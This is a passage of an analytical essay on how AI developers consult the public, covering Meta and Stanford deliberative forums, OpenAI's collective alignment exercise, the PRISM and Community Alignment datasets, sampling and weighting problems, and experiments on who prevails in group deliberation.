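Later in 2023, Meta held its first public forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab uses Deliberative Polling, in which people answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of video discussions about 38 proposals, such as whether a chatbot may use a person's past conversations. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk.

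Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, where it has many users. The polling firm YouGov recruited participants from its panels, which people join by choice. Participants used their country's main language. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part, or 9.4% of those interviewed.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the results, after weighting, apply to the general population of each country. Part of their evidence is that participants and a control group rated the proposals similarly before the event. But the people in the control group had also said they wanted to take part, so the comparison can only show whether participants resembled other volunteers, not whether they resembled the 10,868 people who weren't interested. Even on this easier test, the German participants differed from the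 control group on 13 of 36 proposals, although most gaps were below one point on a ten-point scale.

The forum's American participants were probably more experienced with chatbots than the public was. Before the discussions, 59.5% of them said they had used ChatGPT or something similar, while Pew Research Center surveys from around that time found that only about a fifth of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions were not identical, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Non-users in the forum tended to be more cautious, and were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. The forum therefore probably made the public look more permissive than it was, at least before the discussions, which generally narrowed the gap between users and non-users.

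Meta did not promise to adopt particular results. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta explained that it designs the forums around broad principles because the technology changes so quickly, and that its teams were reviewing the findings to help plan future work. It is sensible to avoid asking about details that will soon be out of date, but the focus on broad principles also makes it hard for participants to tell whether anything changed as a result.

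A second forum on generative AI, in October 2024, involved 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. After feedback from outside groups, the organisers promised to publish more about the forums' effects and to share with participants what they had learned, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

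In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a joint forum for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. In it, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or buying on a user's behalf. Non-profits and academics checked the briefing materials. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to give agents low-risk work but wary of using them for medical or financial tasks without safeguards such as approving each action first. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but doesn't name a product that changed because of them. More companies were due to join a second forum in 2026.

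Meta and Stanford also held a forum that month on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The 319 participants, all Americans, considered five answers to who should decide how people use the glasses in public: users, companies, governments, the AI assistant, or nobody. Participants could support more than one answer. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), 67.9% supported leaving the decision to users after the discussion, while 38.9% supported leaving it to governments. Many worried about the glasses recording bystanders without consent, but none of the five answers let bystanders decide.

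### Ranking replies for OpenAI

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company reports asking about 1,000 people to judge replies to questions on which reasonable people disagree. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

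Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts OpenAI had selected, ranked four replies to each one and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI wanted detailed reasoning about specific cases, which is hard to get from people commenting on a long policy document. An AI system then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, so the company could see where participants' rankings differed from its rules.

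The ranking system and people agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were over political, sexual or graphic content, and replies that criticised pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. If the 80% counts pairs of replies, it is less impressive, since guessing would get half of them right. OpenAI also notes that it had already trained the ranking system on data about human preferences. Where the Model Spec is vague, the system may therefore have agreed with people because of that training rather than the rules.

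OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI system looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But OpenAI wants to consult many more people, and a researcher can't read the responses of a million.

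Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI argues that people who judge one reply at a time can't see what a rule would do across a whole platform. Helping one person write a political message may be harmless, but the same permission could let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the company to decide which of the public's preferences are well informed enough to count. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it left the questions they disagreed on for later research. It did publish the data, so others can check its interpretation. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as something OpenAI is investing in.

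### Would other people have chosen a different model?

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of participants changes which model people prefer. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The work took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour. Participants chose their own topics, and some of the instructions encouraged them to bring up their values or something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated the replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

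The test used the American and British participants, about 300 from each country, whom Prolific had matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers repeatedly drew a small panel $S$ from one country's participants and let it choose the model with the highest average rating. They then imagined that everyone in a wider population $P$ had to use that model, and calculated how highly those people had rated it. If $r_{im}$ is person $i$'s average rating of model $m$, the panel's choice and the population's satisfaction with it are

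$$m^*(S) = \arg\max_m \; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} r_{im}, \qquad W_P(S) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} r_{i,\,m^*(S)}$$

with each average taken over the people who had rated that model. Four kinds of panel were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. The other three had 100 people each, but only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

Small panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels of men also did worse for Americans as a whole than mixed panels of the same size, which were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. Panels of white people seemed to do slightly better than mixed panels for the American population on average, but non-white people were worse off. This can happen because the majority counts for more in the average.

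No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when it appeared with three others, so a single model for the whole country will not be most people's first choice.

Kirk and colleagues also ranked all 21 models using different groups of participants. One model fell seven places among people in Asia, while another rose seven among people in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since random panels of 100 disagreed widely about which of the top ten models was best. The rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well on controversial topics but not in ordinary conversation, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

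These results are good evidence that a panel of 100 is too small to choose between similar models, but weaker evidence of what any particular group prefers. The models date from 2023, all the participants spoke English, and choosing a finished model is simpler than training a new one. Nobody seems to have repeated the sampling test with newer models and published the results. *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on the same data to study personalised chatbots, describes the original sample as skewed towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

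### When every reply has the same values

Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only from the replies it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the developer will learn which of them people like best, but will not discover that many people wanted a religious one.

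Researchers, most of them at Meta, had YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in local languages. Participants chose between replies that expressed different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four replies from a model included none that favoured tradition, or none that favoured security.

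Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn the missing values from PRISM's prompts. An AI judge picked the reply that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original replies, the retrained models beat the untrained ones only about half the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 70–90%. The test shows that PRISM's replies had limited what a model could learn, but because the same AI judge marked the results, it doesn't show that real users would have been happier. OpenAI's exercise partly avoided the problem with PRISM's replies by including three meant to reflect different opinions.

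Meta used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset that developers can use to train models. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of them are in languages other than English. A data-labelling company paid participants between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Participants completed training and attention tests, and auditors checked their written explanations. These controls keep out people who click at random, but they may also favour educated people who can treat the task as a job, since the typical participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

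### People without an account

The table shows who could take part in some of these exercises, and how.

| Exercise | People | Recruitment | Language | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 | survey company, US | English | vote on statements |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 | YouGov panels, 4 countries | English, German, Portuguese, Spanish | discuss and rate proposals |
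| PRISM, 2023 | 1,500 | Prolific | English | chat with models and rate replies |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 1,000 | residents of 19 countries | English needed for reading | rank replies |
| Meta forum on AI glasses, 2025 | 319 | national sample, US | English | discuss and rate proposals |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | data-labelling company, 5 countries | English, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese | choose between replies |

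Amélia, the fictional radio organiser from Mozambique, would have found it hard to join any of these consultations. Two used Portuguese, but only for people in Brazil. Her listeners face more obstacles. Those who share a basic phone with their family can't join a weekend of video calls or compare four long replies on a screen, and those who have never worked online have no reason to open an account with a research platform.

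The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI, cover far more countries. The project recruits participants through Prolific, and each dialogue takes 15 to 60 minutes, according to its *Global Dialogues*. Participants write answers on a platform called Remesh and vote on each other's. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that it ran six dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in total, and used AI to translate. Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, says that traditional methods would have taken years and cost millions of dollars. Even if that is exaggerated, no developer could run a citizens' assembly in 70 countries every two months.

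The Collective Intelligence Project describes the sample in one round as 1,000 people from around 70 countries, stratified to be representative. That is an average of about 14 people per country, too few to show what people in any one country think. The sample was drawn from Prolific. Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States were mostly in Europe and North America, and had to set separate quotas for 33 countries to stop a few from dominating. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one in five people find a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, but this figure may describe people who do paid tasks online better than it describes the world's population.

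Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If older people make up 10% of a sample but 20% of the population, each of their answers counts double. YouGov weighted Meta's 2023 forum by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race, but the American participants still had far more experience with chatbots than the public. Weighting by chatbot use as well would have helped, provided a good survey existed to show how common chatbot use was among the public.

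Heavy weights also make results less precise. Suppose people with little schooling are 40% of a population but only 50 of the 1,000 people in an online sample. Each of them must count as eight people, and everyone else as about 0.63. A standard formula gives the size of an evenly weighted sample that would be about as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{50 \times 8^2 + 950 \times 0.63^2} \approx 280$$

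The organisers have paid for 1,000 answers, but their results are only as precise as 280 answers would give. The 50 heavily weighted respondents may also be unusual among people with little schooling, since they do surveys online.

As with lotteries for citizens' assemblies, weighting cannot make up for leaving out people who had no chance of taking part. If 60% of a country's people are online, and 30% of those online want access to AI to come first, compared with 70% of those offline, the true national figure is 46%. An online sample would give about 30% however large it is, and weighting by age or schooling may barely change that.

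Telephone surveys reach some of these people. For the *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* by UNDP, the UN's development agency, interviewers in most countries called randomly generated phone numbers. The survey used web panels only in places such as Germany and the United States, where panel members had been chosen at random. Gallup, with Microsoft as a partner, is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. But Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness of AI varies. It is also hard to compare four chatbot replies over the phone. A developer could instead ask both its online panel and a phone sample a few simple questions, then publish how the two groups' answers differ.

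### The same question in another format

A person may sincerely agree that a chatbot should protect free speech, rank an offensive reply last, and decide after an hour's discussion that users should control the setting themselves. Voting on a statement shows whether people support a principle when they don't have to give anything up for it, while ranking replies shows how they react to particular wording, including its length and tone. Discussion lets people weigh one aim against another, but only those with hours to spare will take part, and the organisers choose the experts and the briefing materials.

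Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important it was to them that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how far the same qualities explained their choice of model. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topic, the models or the design of the task could explain this, since a person who cares about facts can't choose a reply for its accuracy if all four are accurate. Still, a developer could end up with a different chatbot by writing rules from the first set of ratings than by training a model on the second.

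Meta's forums put the same questions to the same people before and after discussion. This table shows some of the answers about AI glasses.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses should decide for themselves what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| The user should control what they record | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Workplaces and schools should set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% |
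| There should be no rules for public places | 35.8% | 24.3% |

Opposition to the first proposal rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, much more than support fell, as people who had been undecided or neutral made up their minds. A quick poll would have shown the same side ahead on all four questions but understated its final lead. For example, only 47.9% opposed having no rules for public places before the discussion, compared with 64.5% afterwards. The discussions may have had a larger effect on people's general attitude to AI. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after the discussions, by between one and 12 percentage points. Participants may have learned about benefits they had not known of, or the materials and experts may have favoured AI. A forum run by critics of the industry, with the same participants, would help to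 distinguish between these explanations.

People can also discuss the questions with a chatbot instead of with each other. When researchers tried this with questions from Meta's forum and an earlier American deliberative poll, the changes in participants' views correlated positively with those seen in the group discussions. Chatbots could make discussion cheap enough to offer to many more people, but a developer that uses its own chatbot would have a great deal of control over what participants hear.

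The Collective Intelligence Project ran a round of Global Dialogues on AI agents alongside Stanford's forum for the six companies, as it announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. The two used different formats and recruited different people in different countries, so either the format or the participants could explain a gap between their results. To isolate the effect of the format, an organiser would need to recruit one group and randomly assign its members to vote, rank replies or discuss.

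## Once people are in the room, what decides whose view prevails?

Researchers have randomly varied a meeting's voting rule, its mix of participants and the person leading the discussion to see how each affects the results. Each affected who spoke, whom the others thought influential or what the group put on record.

### Five people and a voting rule

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, assigned 470 people at two sites in the United States to 94 groups of five. Each group had between zero and five women, and a roll of the dice determined whether it would decide by majority or unanimously. The members knew that they would later do a task for money, and they first had to choose the fairest way to share the group's earnings, which would apply to their own pay. They talked for about 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and voted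 by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure how long each person spoke.

If everyone spoke equally, each person would speak for 20% of the time. The table shows the average share per woman and per man in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
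| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

At these rates, a lone woman among four men would speak for just over three minutes of a 25-minute discussion under majority rule, and each man for nearly five and a half. Under unanimity, she would speak for about four and a half minutes. Karpowitz and colleagues think she would speak more because a group that needs every vote has a reason to hear every member, while a majority can ignore the rest.

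Unanimity also helped men when they were few. A lone man among four women took 29% of the speaking time under unanimity and 18% under majority rule. So the rule helps whoever is in the minority, including people who already had plenty of influence.

Each figure in the table comes from only six to ten groups, and one result doesn't fit the theory. In groups of three women and two men that used majority rule, the women still spoke much less than the men, even though they were the majority. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that this may be noise, or that women need a large majority before the gap closes.

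After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Among groups with one or two women, a woman received the most votes or tied for the most in two of 16 groups (13%) under majority rule and four of 16 (25%) under unanimity. If every member had the same chance, the figure would be about 28%. These counts are too small to prove much by themselves, but an analysis of the votes in all 64 mixed groups supports the same conclusion. Speaking time accounted for an estimated 59% of the effect on influence. That estimate is less certain than the other results because the researchers did not assign speaking time at random, and people may talk more when others already defer to them.

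Interruptions are part of the explanation. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, reports that in the same experiment, women in the minority under majority rule had a "negative balance of interruptions" when they spoke, and that both they and others then saw them as less influential. The balance was positive under unanimity or when there were many women.

### From speaking time to the group's choice

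Unequal speaking time mattered more because the men did not raise the same subjects. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert, in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women’s Distinctive Voice?*, searched the transcripts for words about children, families, the poor and people in need. In American surveys, women mention these subjects more often than men when asked about the country's problems. Under majority rule, women used 6.3 such words per thousand when they were outnumbered and 15 when they outnumbered the men. Under unanimity, they used about 11 in both cases.

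Under majority rule, only 13% of outnumbered women mentioned children, compared with 46% under unanimity. Among men under majority rule, 19% mentioned children in groups with one woman, compared with 62% in groups with four women, though the 62% figure is based on only eight men.

The groups also had to set a minimum income, which averaged about $27,000. Under majority rule, groups with more women than men set it $3,580 higher than groups with more men, after controlling for location and the number of liberals in each group. Under unanimity there was no clear difference.

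The result could reflect who attended rather than how the discussion went, since adding women to a group may add people who already want a higher minimum income. The controls for political views make this less likely, as does the lack of a clear difference under unanimity, where membership changed in the same way. A stricter comparison keeps the membership constant and changes only the decision rule. In groups with few women, unanimity produced a higher minimum income than majority rule, but this evidence is weaker, with a one-tailed p-value just under 0.06.

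One finding suggests that speaking more forcefully may not make up for small numbers. When women were outnumbered under majority rule, the more they talked about care rather than taxes and salaries, the less generous the group's decision was. They may have provoked a reaction, or they may have spoken up for the poor because the group was already moving toward a less generous decision.

All the participants were white, non-Hispanic Americans, and they met once, as strangers. Some of the effect persists when people know each other better. In *Strength in Numbers*, Karpowitz, Preece and Stoddard (2020) randomly varied the number of women in student accounting teams that worked together for a whole semester. Teammates saw lone women as less influential than women in majority-female mixed teams, even after allowing for the smaller number of women.

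An experiment in rural Malawi supports part of the American result. Groups of six voted privately on how to protect a community forest, discussed it and voted again. Each woman had more influence when there were more women in the group. The discussion in those groups moved towards subjects that women knew more about, and speaking time did not explain the effect.

These groups differ greatly from the bodies that govern AI, so the findings may not carry over. A standards committee has dozens of members who know each other and have their employers' interests to defend. It also works by consensus, which under ISO's rules requires that no important interest keeps opposing a decision, but does not require unanimity. If the American finding does extend to employers, a campaigner among company engineers would speak more freely under consensus than under majority voting. Consensus would equally protect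 a large company that objected alone.

### Getting an answer

India's constitution requires villages to hold assemblies, called gram sabhas, where residents can question their elected officials. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2019) analysed transcripts of these assemblies from the southern state of Tamil Nadu. The study used software to identify the topics of each speech, to check whether later speakers took up a villager's subject and whether officials gave a relevant reply.

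Villagers at the assemblies challenged officials, demanded transparency and explained what their area needed. But women were less likely than men to speak, to set the agenda or to get a relevant answer from an official.

India reserves some village presidencies for women. Because the law determines which villages must elect a woman, these aren't simply places that already favoured women leaders. Women in these villages were hardly any more likely to speak in assemblies than women in other villages, but those who spoke were more likely to be heard.

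An anti-poverty programme in the same state, the Pudhu Vaazhvu Project, had the opposite effect. In *Unheard Voices*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy compared villages in the programme with similar villages outside it. Women in the programme's villages attended more, were more likely to speak and spoke for longer, but the study found no evidence that they were more likely to set the agenda or get a relevant reply. The villages were matched rather than chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why such a difference would raise women's speaking time and leave the replies unchanged.

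This means that Amélia, the invented radio organiser from Mozambique, might win a slot on the speakers' list at the UN's AI Dialogue without changing how the co-chairs respond. Village officials can at least promise to fix a pump, but the Dialogue's co-chairs control no budget for AI access and don't have to answer anyone. Researchers could apply the Indian method to the Dialogue's transcripts to see which speakers raised subjects that later speakers took up.

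### The person leading the discussion

São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off the west coast of Africa, held a national forum in 2004 on how to spend its expected oil revenue. Residents discussed priorities at local meetings across the country. The organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to the meetings, which let Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) measure how much the leader affected the result in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*.

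If leaders made no difference, two meetings with the same leader would be no more alike than two meetings with different leaders. Any extra similarity must come from the leader, because chance decided who went where. The share of the variation that leaders explain is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{leader}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{leader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{other}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{leader}}$ is the variance between leaders and $\sigma^2_{\text{other}}$ is everything else, such as real differences between villages. For many of the forum's questions, $\rho$ was more than one third. Leaders' personal traits also predicted some of the priorities that their groups recorded. No other study shows so directly that the way a meeting is run can change the values it elicits, since the residents had no say in who led them and the leaders had no say in where they went.

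For example, suppose support for spending on roads varies between meetings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and leaders explain a third of the variance. The standard deviation due to leaders is then $15 \times \sqrt{1/3}$, or about 8.7 points. A meeting whose leader is one standard deviation keener on roads than average would record about nine points more support than it would under an average leader.

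These differences largely cancel out when there are many leaders. With 50 leaders, each running the same number of meetings, the error in the national average falls to 8.7 divided by the square root of 50, or 1.2 points. With four leaders, it is 4.3 points. The UN Dialogue had only four thematic discussions in 2026, so the choice of chairs could matter a good deal.

Having more leaders does not cancel out a bias they all share. If every leader was an educated person from the capital who thought the money should go into savings, comparing the leaders would not reveal the effect of that shared view. Humphreys and colleagues can measure only the differences between leaders, not the total effect of leadership. An AI company that trains all its moderators from one manual likewise can't detect a bias they all share by comparing them with each other.

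Someone can steer a discussion without chairing it. In Myanmar, researchers randomly assigned union leaders to some groups of workers discussing an upcoming negotiation over the national minimum wage. The groups with a union leader moved towards agreement on the union's preferred policy. The leaders were skilled at persuasion, which is partly why they had become leaders. A company's chief lobbyist in an AI working group is probably skilled at it too.

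The result in Tanzania was different, although the subject was similar. After the country discovered large gas reserves, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss how to use the revenue. Participants heard from well-known experts and talked in small groups. The discussions reinforced the public's strong preference for spending the money quickly. They also raised support for independent oversight, for limits on government borrowing and for selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. The researchers found no sign that the facilitator or the other members of a participant's group had influenced these changes.

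The most likely reason for the difference is that the São Tomé forum recorded what each group decided, while the Tanzanian researchers surveyed individuals. A leader who sums up the mood of a meeting can affect the record without changing anyone's mind. The Tanzanian participants also had access to the same experts, so they depended less on what their own facilitator knew.

### Arguments, accents and class

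Participants in summits and standards committees come from different countries and speak different languages, a difficulty that villages mostly lack. EuroPolis, a useful test of this difficulty, brought 348 people from all 27 European Union member states to Brussels in 2009, a week before the European Parliament elections, to discuss immigration and climate change. Interpreters worked in the small groups so people could use their own language.

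Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, scored what participants said using an updated Discourse Quality Index, which covers standards such as whether speakers give reasons and respect other people's positions. Some participants scored highly on every standard, although sceptics had doubted that ordinary citizens could. Opinions changed more often in discussions where speakers gave reasons.

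However, working-class participants were less likely to reach a high standard of argument. If people move towards the better-argued position, and practice in arguing depends on education and work, then a fair-minded discussion can favour the middle class even when nobody is interrupted. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also links changes of opinion to the "selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments", but finds that the link depends on the definition of a good argument. The definition matters for working-class speakers because an index of formal reasoning may undervalue their relevant experience.

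The effects of language and region are harder to separate, because nearly all the Estonian speakers came from Estonia. If a group of Estonians spoke little, they might have lacked confidence, been unused to this kind of meeting or had a poor interpreter. EuroPolis also can't show what happens when everyone has to speak English, as in the unofficial drafting groups at UN negotiations. A better test would give half the groups interpreters and have the other half speak English.

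### Do the advantaged win people over?

Critics of citizens' assemblies have long argued that richer, better-educated people and men bring everyone else round to their opinions. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for this in 21 Deliberative Polls, the format that Meta's forums on AI also used. They examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. By domination, they mean that the group's average opinion moves towards the opinion that its socially advantaged members held at the start. One way to write this is

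$$D = (\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}) \times \operatorname{sign}(\bar{a}_{\text{before}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average for the whole group and $\bar{a}$ is the average for the advantaged members. $D$ is positive when the group moves their way. Suppose that four graduates score a ban on face recognition at 8 out of 10 on average, and six other people score it at 3, so the group's average is 5. If the average rises to 5.6 after discussion, $D$ is 0.6. If it falls to 4.6, $D$ is −0.4.

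Luskin and colleagues found no strong or routine domination. If anything, groups moved very slightly away from the advantaged members' position. Groups did not generally become more extreme, although members' opinions grew a little more alike. Co-author James Fishkin devised Deliberative Polling and also worked on the Tanzanian study, so independent replications would be welcome. But a large effect would have been hard to miss in 2,601 cases.

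This result is compatible with the American experiment on gender, because the two studies measured different things in different conditions. The American groups had to agree on one decision without a moderator or experts, whereas participants in a Deliberative Poll have moderators and balanced briefings, and give their final opinions privately without having to agree. Men could therefore do most of the talking in a Deliberative Poll without changing anyone's opinion.

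It is also compatible with the leader effects in São Tomé. If half the leaders push their groups up by a point and half push them down by the same amount, the leaders have a large effect, but the average $D$ may be close to zero because the pushes are unrelated to what the advantaged members wanted.

This measure would not detect domination of the agenda. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers write the questionnaire in advance, so a subject can't be dropped because quieter members never raised it. A UN co-chair who summarises speeches has no such list, so a subject that nobody mentions is likely to be left out. The reassuring results from Deliberative Polls therefore apply best to the forums that AI companies run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and much less to summits or the Dialogue.

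### Smaller groups, active moderators and secret ballots

Dividing a meeting into small groups makes more speaking time available per person, but it doesn't ensure that people share that time equally. In a 90-minute session, an equal share would be 36 seconds for each of 150 people in one hall, and nine minutes each in groups of ten. But in the American groups, which had only five members, a lone woman still got 40% less time than each man under majority rule.

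A moderator could do that, but there is little evidence on particular rules for moderators. Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often concentrate on airing different views rather than on equal speaking time, and tend not to think about gender at all. All the groups in Meta's forums used the software that prompts quiet people to speak, so we can't tell from the published results what difference it made. An AI company could test this cheaply by switching the prompts off in half the groups and comparing who spoke and how opinions changed. It could also test whether it helps to go round the table once before the open discussion, so that the first speakers don't settle the subject for everyone else.

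A more direct test of secret ballots took place in Cabo Delgado, the Mozambican province north of Amélia's, where communities chose local investments either by secret ballot or by a show of hands. In a student research project, Borne (2023) found that secret voting produced choices closer to what the general population wanted and increased trust in local leaders. A show of hands lets a chief or an employer see who disagrees. Delegates at an AI summit might feel similar pressure if their small country depends on a larger one for aid, as might researchers whose laboratory depends on a company for computing power.

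But a secret ballot protects only the final choice. The American groups also voted secretly, yet lone women still spoke less. In the majority-rule groups, none of them was ever voted the most influential member. Governments also have good reasons to vote openly, since their citizens need to know what they supported. Secret ballots make more sense for members of a citizens' assembly, who represent only themselves.

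### A machine in the chair

In October 2024, Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting procedure combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement. The members then criticised it in writing, and the machine produced a revised version.

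More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The successful statements included points from dissenters while respecting the majority's position. The system used a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so its drafting is weak evidence of what today's models could do.

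The design removes several of the advantages described above. Nobody can interrupt, and a person who writes three sentences counts for as much in the vote as one who writes thirty. But it depends on the predictions being equally good for everyone. If the second model learned mostly from people with typical opinions, it may predict the preferences of someone with unusual ones badly and give that person's "vote" to a statement they dislike. People who struggle to put an argument in writing could also lose influence. As with the leaders in São Tomé, if one model ran every group, its bias would affect them all, and adding more groups would not average it out.

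Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions in which either AI or humans would carry out tasks such as moderation. People who read about the AI version were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. This reluctance was weaker among those who saw more benefits in AI. An assembly on AI policy that mentioned an AI mediator in its invitation letter might therefore recruit too many AI enthusiasts.

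## Which designs change the final decision, and how can that be measured?

Researchers cannot observe what organisers would have decided without a particular participant, so they have to estimate that person's influence. Using different methods, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same meeting.

### Four ways to estimate influence

The simplest method is to count uptake, the share of a group's proposals that appears in the final text or that somebody carries out. Suppose an AI company receives ten proposals from the public and adopts eight, all of which it had already planned. Uptake is 80%, but the public changed nothing. If $u$ is the share of proposals that the company carries out and $b$ is the share it would have carried out anyway, then

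$$\text{influence} = u - b$$

which here is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If the company instead adopts only two of the ten, neither of which it had planned, uptake is much lower but the public has more influence.

Finding $b$ is difficult because organisers seldom write down what they would have done. They could do so with almost no effort by publishing a dated draft before they consult anyone. Anthropic came close to this when it asked the public for chatbot rules, because it had already written its own. Researchers could therefore separate the public's new ideas from those the company already had.

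Researchers can also trace wording from a submission through each draft to the final text. If a phrase first appears in the second draft, just after a trade union proposed it, that is fairly good evidence of the union's influence, though many other organisations may have proposed the same phrase. Tracing also misses the influence of people who keep a sentence out of the text or who talk to a drafter in private. Sometimes drafters keep a proposal but weaken it, as when "companies must test" becomes "companies should consider testing, where appropriate".

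Asking participants whether they made a difference can uncover conversations that nobody wrote down. But participants rarely see how drafters reached a decision, and a well-run process can please them whatever the outcome. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, found that Indonesian villagers who voted directly on a local project were much happier with the result than villagers whose representatives chose it at a meeting, even when the type of project was the same.

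The most convincing method is to compare meetings that differ in only one respect, ideally with a lottery deciding which meeting gets which design. Even this can miss side deals. In one of Olken's villages, the village head persuaded one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to seek a road for the first hamlet later. A researcher who recorded only the winning project would miss that promise. Experiments also need many similar meetings, and there is only one UN Dialogue a year. Researchers could compare it with another conference, but the two would differ in more than their design.

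### Twice the attendance, one more amendment

In an invented example, a committee that writes AI standards has 200 attendees and accepts 100 amendments to each standard. Donors start paying for travel, and the share of attendees from poorer countries rises from 20% to 40%.

| People from poorer countries | Before grants | After grants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attendees | 20% | 40% |
| Amendments proposed | 10 | 30 |
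| Amendments accepted | 5 | 6 |
| Uptake | 50% | 20% |
| Share of all accepted amendments | 5% | 6% |
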